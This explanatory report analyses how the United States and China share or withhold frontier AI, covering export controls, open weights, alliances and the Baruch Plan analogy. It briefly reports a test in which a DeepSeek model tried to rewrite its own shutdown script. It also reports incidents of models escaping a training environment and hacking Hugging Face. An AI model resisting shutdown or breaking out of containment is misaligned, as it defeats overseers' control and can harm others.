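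Through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, the United States offers other countries a place in the AI supply chain. Members cooperate on the minerals, chip factories, energy and data centres that AI requires, and try to reduce their reliance on any single supplier, chiefly China. Early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration that members sign is not legally binding.

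Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was one of the first signatories, yet most buyers there have needed a licence for advanced American chips since November 2026. Washington trusts Singapore to help build the supply chain but evidently still regards it as a possible route for smuggling. Pax Silica also depends on what its members already make, such as Japan's chip-making materials and South Korea's memory chips, so the United States gets at least as much from the arrangement as it gives.

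The United States signed technology agreements with Britain on 18 September 2025, with Japan on 28 October and with South Korea the next day. All three are memoranda of understanding, which express intentions and create no legal duties. They cover AI alongside fields such as quantum computing. The agreement with Britain calls for cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes and joint research programmes that use AI in science. The agreements with Japan and South Korea include cooperation on exporting AI technology and protecting it from rivals.

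These agreements are also easy to suspend. In December 2025, Washington paused its agreement with Britain because of disputes over British trade policy, including food standards and a digital services tax. A joint frontier laboratory would need years of steady funding and shared access to secrets. If trade disputes can interrupt much looser cooperation, other governments would have reason to doubt that Washington would stay in a joint laboratory.

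Britain has had the closest access to American frontier models, through testing. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their testing institutes would work together on tests of advanced AI. Both institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, including the models' abilities in biology and hacking. The wider network of testing institutes has mostly worked on common methods, so its other members get less access.

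In these tests, British government officials used American frontier models before the public could, which is more than any export package offers. The companies allowed this voluntarily, kept the weights, and decided when to release the models. The testers could report a danger but had no power to stop a release.

The table sets out what a partner gets from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Products | Supply-chain access | Test results | Share in building frontier models |
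|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Yes, at a price | For some foreign suppliers | No | No |
| Pax Silica | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement with Britain | Mainly through private investment | Limited | Cooperation between institutes | No, but joint research using AI in science |
| Agreements with Japan and South Korea | Yes, including joint exports | Yes | Cooperation between institutes | No |
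| Joint testing with Britain | No | No | Yes | No |

### Has Washington agreed to build a frontier model with another state?

No public agreement to do so is known. The most likely places for one are the two presidential memoranda on AI and national security, the export rules, the order that created the export programme, the Pax Silica declaration, the three technology agreements and the accounts of joint testing, but the public versions of these documents contain no such commitment. An agreement may still exist, because both memoranda have classified annexes and allies often keep the details of defence cooperation secret.

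The United States develops narrower AI with its allies. In December 2023 the defence ministers of the AUKUS countries (Australia, Britain and the United States) announced that their forces would use common AI algorithms to process sonar data from patrol aircraft. The three countries share both the software and the data. But sharing a program that helps find submarines reveals little about how to train a general-purpose model, and it doesn't expose any private company's most valuable secret.

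Some foreign governments have bought a stake in frontier AI instead. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. These investors share in any profits, but a minority stake does not normally entitle a government to see a model's weights, send its scientists to help train the model or decide when the company may release it.

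## What does China share, and what does it hold back?

China shares finished AI models far more freely than the United States does. Anyone can download several of the strongest Chinese models, run them on their own machines and alter them. China also trains people from developing countries. It offers other governments much less computing power and data, and it has not publicly let any of them help develop a frontier model. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on its most advanced AI technology, although companies could still publish their models with little delay.

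### What officials mean by open sharing

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the words "open source and openness" to China's AI plan of 2017, which predates today's large language models. They then meant sharing technical advances across the economy. Officials now use them mainly for open weights, but the broader meaning survives, so a promise of openness can refer to four quite different things:

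- Publishing open weights gives everyone a finished model.
- Training people gives other countries engineers and officials who know how to use AI.
- Supplying computing power and data gives them the means to run models or train their own.
- Opening the development process would let outsiders see how a company trains its next model, and perhaps help decide how to do it.

Only opening the development process would resemble pooling. In the same speech, Xi also asked countries to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance security and control with openness.

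### Training people from developing countries

China's main training programme is the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced it on 25 September 2024, less than three months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same subject. China and Zambia hosted the UN meeting where he announced it, and representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the plan as five visions and ten actions. Under the plan, China promised to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

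The training had already begun earlier that month, when Shanghai hosted the first workshop. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu opened it by video, and UN Secretary-General Guterres attended. Ma's address, *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (Ma, 2024), presents the training as part of making AI governance fairer. That December, China and Zambia launched a "group of friends" on AI capacity building at the UN. Such groups are informal caucuses where diplomats coordinate on one subject, and they have no power over members' policies.

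A year later China added a programme for using AI abroad, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025). It calls for the "deep integration" of AI into economic and social development, in line with the UN's development goals. It is named after "AI Plus", a domestic programme to spread AI through Chinese industry and public services. A country that joins may get better crop forecasts or hospital software, but these are uses of finished technology.

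It is hard to judge how much China had delivered by late 2026, because the easiest results to trace are workshops and meetings, which show little about what participants did when they got home. WAICO, which could take over part of this work, had not yet started. The training may still be valuable, because a ministry with no AI specialists gains little from a free model. But it does not prepare anyone to train a frontier model, which takes experience that people mostly get inside the few companies that do it.

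### Who decides to publish the weights?

Company strategy explains more of China's open releases than state policy does. Chinese law does not require companies to publish weights, and some keep their best models closed. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The search company Baidu argued for closed models until DeepSeek's success, then published the weights of several of its models in June 2025. These choices suggest that Beijing had not ordered companies to be open.

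Scarce chips give Chinese AI companies one reason to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips struggles to serve millions of users while also training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of China's open-weight developers with two shocks in late 2022, when Washington restricted chip sales in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Publishing the weights also helps a little-known company attract investors and staff, as DeepSeek found in January 2025.

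The Chinese government also benefits from open models, which put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, may bring business to Chinese cloud providers, and undercut American developers' prices. Webster points out that officials could stop any release. They evidently considered the risks of publishing three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, acceptable. The state has contributed mostly permission and encouragement, which it can withdraw.

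Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to do so. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise against the Party would still have to reach people over closely monitored platforms. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. In July 2026, American and British government testers judged that top Chinese models were still significantly behind at hacking. Beijing's tolerance may not last as the models get better at it.

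Publishing weights also makes safeguards harder to maintain, because someone who downloads a model does not get the filters that run on the company's servers. A foreign government that uses the weights must supply its own safeguards. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

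### What changed in 2026

The first sign of a change came in July, when Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials had also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Nine days later, in Shanghai, Xi praised openness.

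The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder than a ban on releases. China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December.

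One set of limits applies to large models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which gave three measures: training that used more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or abilities among the ten best in the world. The first figure matches the threshold in Biden's rules. The top-ten test is unusual because an unchanged model could drop out of the top ten when foreign competitors improve.

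A model's treatment also depends on its training data and how a company sends it abroad. The table combines the announcement, the commerce ministry's explanation and the state-media account.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use or pass on technology already public through open releases or papers | No control |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or API (a connection between programs) | No control |
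| Publish AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Do joint research with foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre | Ordinary licence |
| Export a large model trained on China's "core data" | Ban |

"Core data" is a category in Chinese law for the information that matters most to national security and the economy. The draft would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

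Officials could read some of the other limits broadly. A commerce ministry spokesperson listed AI that generates and modifies malicious code among the prohibited technologies, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities among the restricted ones. A general-purpose model that is good at programming can often do some of both. Open releases can continue much as before if officials apply these categories only to specialised tools, but applying them to whole models could stop the release of China's best ones.

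The ministry presented the controls as a way to keep AI under human control and out of the hands of "non-state actors" who might misuse it, a concern similar to one Bessent had raised in May. But automatic licences for open releases do little to address that concern. The controls are better suited to keeping particular technologies from foreign companies and governments.

Registration began on 16 October, before the list was final. Exporters must report the recipient, the country, the technology and its intended use before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the process and may publish models and license them overseas, according to the same CCTV-linked account. This suggests that Beijing does not intend to end open releases soon. Catherine Thorbecke reached a similar view in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't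 killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), where she argued that Beijing was showing that it could cut off the supply.

Chinese companies can still publish model weights, but since October 2026 they have had to register them as a technology export. Registration gives the government a list of what is leaving the country and a procedure it could tighten. US export law moved in the opposite direction, as Washington dropped its own control on weights a month after Beijing proposed one. American companies nevertheless keep the weights of their leading models secret, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

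In a policy published on 3 December, DeepSeek separated approval for online services from approval for releasing weights, so it may offer a model on its website but withhold the weights. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. These checks could delay or prevent releases more often as DeepSeek's models become stronger.

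### Limits on people and company sales

China guards the people who build AI more closely. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows that China has a general travel ban for AI staff.

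In spring 2026 China's state planning commission also blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The commission reasoned that Manus had developed its core technology in China and had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an unsigned online digest. The commission cited rules on foreign investment and data exports, as well as the technology catalogue. A Chinese start-up therefore cannot rely on moving abroad to escape these controls.

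Chinese officials later discussed closer oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly of companies that develop AI agents, according to TechRepublic's July article *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Exporters must now register before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology.

These restrictions matter more for joint development than the rules on publishing weights. In a shared laboratory, Chinese researchers would need to explain unpublished methods to foreign colleagues every day. The Chinese government would find that hard to accept, at least if Americans worked there, because it already discourages its best researchers from visiting the United States.

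### The drive for Chinese chips

China has little computing power to share, and it wants to stop depending on American chips. In November 2026, Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for licensed H200s because China was trying to build its own chip supply. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

Low orders for the H200 fit what Beijing has told its companies. In 2025, according to press reports, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's weaker chips, and officials told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. But low orders don't prove that China no longer needs the H200, because buyers may also be put off by the American licence conditions or worried that Washington will change its mind again.

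In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips but have learned to work around the shortage. Their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. Companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which they would have had less reason to do if Huawei could supply enough. The low orders for H200s therefore reflect Beijing's priorities more than the quality of Chinese chips.

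China's chip factories also depend on foreign suppliers. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite export restrictions. The committee favours tighter controls, so it has reason to stress gaps in the current ones, but its finding also shows that China cannot yet make all the machines it needs.

Beijing's export policy reflects this dependence: it wants to keep the know-how at home while using foreign factories for as long as it must. In July, officials asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from producing advanced chips from Chinese designs. The October draft instead offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that send their designs to foreign factories. It would still restrict exports of the technology for designing AI chips that place several components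 side by side or stack them in layers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft's provision for computing centres abroad follows similar reasoning. Chinese companies can get automatic licences for centres they build and run themselves. A host country gains faster access to AI services and perhaps some jobs, but the Chinese company decides who may use the chips and can leave when its contract ends.

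### What a foreign government gets from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model published in January 2025, is now far behind the frontier, but it is a good example because DeepSeek documented it unusually well. Suppose Indonesia's government wants to use R1 in its ministries and eventually build something comparable.

| What Indonesia needs | Does it get it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, under the permissive MIT licence | It can run, alter and redistribute R1 without asking anyone |
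| Technical report | Yes | Its scientists can study the main methods and test results |
| Training data | No | They cannot check what R1 learned from or repeat the training |
| Training code | Only some components | They must write much of the rest themselves |
| Computing power | No | It has to buy or rent chips |
| A say over the next model | No | DeepSeek decides what to build and whether to publish it |

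R1 has 671 billion parameters, and one server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on. The H200 computes at about the same speed, so Indonesia's server would need roughly 40 years to repeat that training, even if DeepSeek supplied the missing data and code. Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started a project within days of R1's release to reconstruct what DeepSeek had left out.

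The weights still give Indonesia more independence than most American offers do. It can keep its citizens' data on its own server, and neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. But Chinese developers build some political censorship into the weights, so Indonesia would have to test for it and, to get different answers, retrain the model. It would also need a new release every few months to keep up, which the developers have no obligation to provide.

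When China publishes a model, it gives up exclusive possession of a finished product but keeps the chips, the unpublished methods and all decisions about what comes next. This is far from pooling. Publishing a model requires no agreement with any other state, so it hardly counts as a step toward international commitment, however useful the model is.

The October draft leaves some room for closer cooperation. Besides the automatic licences for joint research, the commerce ministry promised WAICO members "more convenience and support" for exports needed for training, technology sharing and writing common rules. Chinese export law might therefore allow a Chinese company to develop a model with Brazilian researchers, for example. But the draft does not require any company to invite them, and the ministry did not offer to fund such a project or supply it with chips.

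## How much do these positions reveal about willingness to pool?

The official positions are weak evidence of whether either government would pool frontier AI, because a government could take most of them whatever it plans to do later. It can praise cooperation or reject global governance without committing itself to anything. The actions that required some sacrifice suggest that each government wants to keep its best technology from the other, but they are weaker evidence of what either would share with friendly countries.

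### Cheap and costly signals

A signal reveals little about a government's intentions if the government could send it whatever those intentions were. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a credible signal must require a dishonest sender to give something up, though not necessarily an honest one. Suppose two governments have agreed to cap their training runs, and one of them lets inspectors into every large data centre. The inspections would expose that government if it were cheating, but would do it little harm, apart from the loss of some secrets, if it were keeping its promise.

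*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by incurring them in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In 2023 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applied these ideas to AI and added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are incurred over time, for example through continuing checks on the chips in a data centre. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them later.

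A speech in favour of cooperation reveals little about a government's willingness to pool if unwilling governments would often give one too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a government is willing, and the government then gives such a speech. If 80% of willing governments and 60% of unwilling ones would do the same, the chance rises only to about 13%. If the government instead does something that 80% of willing governments but only 5% of unwilling ones would do, the chance rises to 64%.

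Yoder argues that states find it harder to show goodwill than resolve, for reasons that apply well to AI. A rising state has a motive to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong, so Washington has some reason to discount Chinese offers. Honest states also hesitate to send costly signals, because disarming or opening up can leave them exposed to others. The lack of such signals from either government is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness than it seems. A cooperative act may also concern an issue that the other side cares little about, and so do little to show goodwill.

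### Six official acts

In a September 2025 speech at the Security Council, Kratsios rejected centralized control of AI. The United States gave up almost nothing by doing so, since no UN body had such control. A government that hoped to build frontier AI with Britain and Japan could have given the same speech. CSET counts policy statements as a way of tying hands, but this one constrained the United States only loosely. A year later, Trump agreed to a dialogue with China without obvious political damage.

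The American vote against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 was a more difficult step, because it separated the United States from its usual allies, and abstaining would have been easier. The vote is good evidence that the administration dislikes UN bodies on AI, and so that it would refuse a laboratory under the UN. It provides very little evidence of how the administration would respond to a laboratory that a few governments might set up on their own.

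American chipmakers may lose sales because of the November 2026 rule on rented chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' fears that the new curbs would strain the US-China détente. A US government preparing to train models with Chinese researchers would be unlikely to take those risks, although it might restrict chips now to trade the restrictions away later. Of the six acts, this rule is the most informative about US willingness to pool, but mainly about its willingness to pool with China.

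In October 2023, China called for talks on a UN institution to govern AI. This should barely change anyone's estimate of China's willingness to pool, because China described no powers for the institution and wanted consensus. Even a government determined never to admit an inspector could have published the same text.

China ratified the agreement on WAICO in November 2026. It has to host the organisation, and failure would embarrass Xi. But a government that wanted only influence would accept these burdens just as readily as one that wanted to pool. Yoder notes that a state reassures a rival by contributing to the international order that the rival prefers. China designed WAICO, so supporting it does little to reassure Washington.

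Under China's draft export controls of October 2026, Chinese companies would bear the cost of registration and perhaps lose some foreign customers, which suggests that Beijing is serious about guarding its best methods. The draft would also grant automatic licences for joint research, which suggests some willingness to pool, but ministries could withdraw them at any time.

None of these acts commits either government to a continuing sacrifice. An offer to let the other government count the chips in one of its data centres every few months, without first demanding the same in return, would be much better evidence of willingness to pool than another speech.

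### Three explanations of China's position

Chinese officials may sincerely want common control because they fear the technology. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that concern about AI safety was growing quickly among China's scientific and political elite. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese scholars helped write, argues that verification could widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. The best objection is that China has never proposed letting outsiders check its laboratories. If it did, and named a limit they could check, this explanation would be much stronger.

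China may instead want standing among developing countries, which Caixin Global and SESEC suggested was a motive for WAICO. This would explain why Chinese diplomats put capacity building ahead of safety and often abstain where the United States votes no. It doesn't explain the talks with Washington, which gain China little support in Africa or Latin America. If WAICO writes safety rules, a good test will be whether the first ones constrain Chinese companies, since a government interested only in standing would not let them.

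Alternatively, China may be doing what suits a country that is behind in AI. Rules slow the leader most, and open access helps everyone else catch up. Yoder describes a similar uncertainty in the 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether China cooperated with existing institutions out of conviction or to avoid opposition while it grew.

If this is right, China's support for international control should fade as its companies catch up. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. Beijing proposed its export controls about a week after the last estimate, though officials had discussed similar limits in July. But China's position on the UN has hardly changed since 2023, even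 as the gap has narrowed. Defenders of this explanation can answer that China is still behind where it matters most, because it has far less computing power.

### Three explanations of the American position

American officials present their refusal as a matter of sovereignty. The strongest evidence that this is their real reason comes from outside AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. Few of them have much to do with AI, so protecting an American lead in the technology doesn't explain the withdrawal. But his officials also urged G20 governments to avoid AI rules of their own, and American chip controls bind sellers in other countries. If sovereignty were the real objection, the administration should be willing to consider a limit agreed directly with Beijing, with no international body to run it.

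A country in the lead also has an interest in refusing limits. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, quotes Trump's post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Biden was much friendlier to international norms but still ordered his agencies to preserve the American lead, so this interest has persisted across a change of president.

A country that leads in AI could still accept some forms of control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons while most others promised not to build any, and a similar agreement on AI could protect the American lead. The way to tell whether Washington is protecting its lead or its sovereignty would be to see what it does if China draws level. It would become more interested in limits if its concern is the lead, but would still object to any international body if its concern is sovereignty.

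The refusal could also be a bargaining position. States in a negotiation gain by exaggerating their differences, as Yoder explains, so American officials may sound more hostile to agreed limits than they are. Trump has relaxed one security measure in exchange for money, allowing sales of the H200 chip for a share of the revenue. Welch points out that Trump rejected calls to slow down while his administration set up a nominally voluntary review of models before release.

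However, no American official has said what the US would want in return for accepting international limits on AI, as a bargaining position would require. American diplomats also repeat the refusal in UN committees where nobody is offering them anything. The bargaining explanation would gain support if Trump softened his position in Miami in exchange for something like soybean purchases or a tariff deal.

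These explanations can all be partly true. Concern for sovereignty best explains the UN votes, and the wish to stay ahead best explains the chip rules. China is behind in AI and has many supporters at the UN, so it benefits from working there, which is enough to explain most of its texts. But that does not explain its interest in an incident channel, which suggests at least some real worry about accidents.

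### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed international control of atomic energy at the UN. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | All parties ban atomic weapons |
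| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | The authority runs dangerous plants and inspects others | A committee works out the details |
| Violations | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the Security Council veto intact |

The authority Baruch proposed would have been at the top of the ladder of commitment. It would have run all dangerous atomic plants, had the sole right to research atomic explosives, and led the world in atomic knowledge. The US government therefore went much further towards pooling in public in 1946 than either the US or China has gone on AI.

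The two plans differed most in who had to go first. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the Soviet plan would have disarmed it before anyone had set up inspections. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". His own plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, before the United States had given up much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway through and lost almost nothing.

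The veto was another obstacle. An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Baruch added enforcement and insisted that no Security Council member could veto a punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, since the only real penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war.

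The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows how easily a government can improve its offer without changing its aims. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

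The Americans were not much more sincere by then. Zaidi and Dafoe find that US officials had lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout, and the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949.

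A similar dispute could easily arise over AI, with each side asking the other to give up its main advantage first. China wants equal rights to develop AI and an end to chip controls, and leaves the details of international control for later. An American government willing to consider limits would probably want to inspect Chinese data centres before it relaxed the chip controls.

Smaller steps might help. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, a senior American science official, proposed starting with an exchange of scientific information, adding inspections gradually and converting the bombs to peaceful uses last. The SI Dialogue resembles Bush's first stage. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends something similar for AI, starting with limited information about incidents and sharing more over time. But a government can accept the first stage without intending to reach the last.

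AI may also be harder to bring under international control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop AI and that compliance is more difficult to verify. They also note that more bombs add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. AI has no obvious threshold like this, so a country in the lead may never feel that it has enough. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case.

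### How fixed are the positions?

The American position moved less between September 2025 and September 2026 than the new dialogue might suggest. At the UN, Trump repeated the rejection of global control three days before the White House announced the SI Dialogue. Talks between two governments do not create an international body, so he could accept them without contradicting anything Kratsios had said.

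The administration became more willing to talk. Welch lists several incidents that may have contributed, including OpenAI models that broke out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and escapes by models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Trump and Xi had already decided in May to hold talks, so these incidents cannot explain that decision, but they may explain why the September agreement included a channel for incidents.

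Neither leader became more willing to slow down. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported before the September summit that both seemed uninterested in a slowdown or even hostile to it, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for one. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, also expected little agreement. They were largely right, since the summit produced a dialogue but no limit. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, later said that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

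An AI accident worse than any so far could quickly change these positions. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that radical proposals become acceptable when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and normal politics seems to have failed. No AI incident has yet had an effect comparable to that of Hiroshima, which itself did not lead to an agreement on international control.

#### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

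Some official advisers in Washington want the US to race for advanced AI rather than develop it jointly with China. In November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, published its annual report. The report's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, with long-term contracts for American AI and data centre companies and priority access to supplies.

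The commission can only advise, and Congress has not set up the programme it recommended. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that such a programme would provoke China, which might sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Still, the recommendation shows that a body appointed by leaders of both parties saw AGI as a race to win.

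The original Manhattan Project also involved pooling. Britain moved its atomic expertise into the American programme and became a junior partner. In August 1946, while Baruch was still negotiating at the UN, Congress cut off most of this cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted sharing atomic information with any country. An ally considering a joint AI laboratory would have reason to ask whether a later Congress might do the same.

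#### The bills of 2026

The bills before Congress in 2026 would affect other countries mostly indirectly. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January with bipartisan support, deals with them explicitly. It would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. This would make it harder for a president to offer Beijing chips as part of an agreement on AI.

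The main safety bills concern companies. One is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares it with a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He finds Anthropic's draft much weaker and argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

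A US president can only promise Beijing what he can make American companies do, and at present he relies heavily on voluntary commitments. If Congress gave the government power to block a dangerous model, he could agree to a limit and enforce it at home, and a later president could not cancel that power by executive order.
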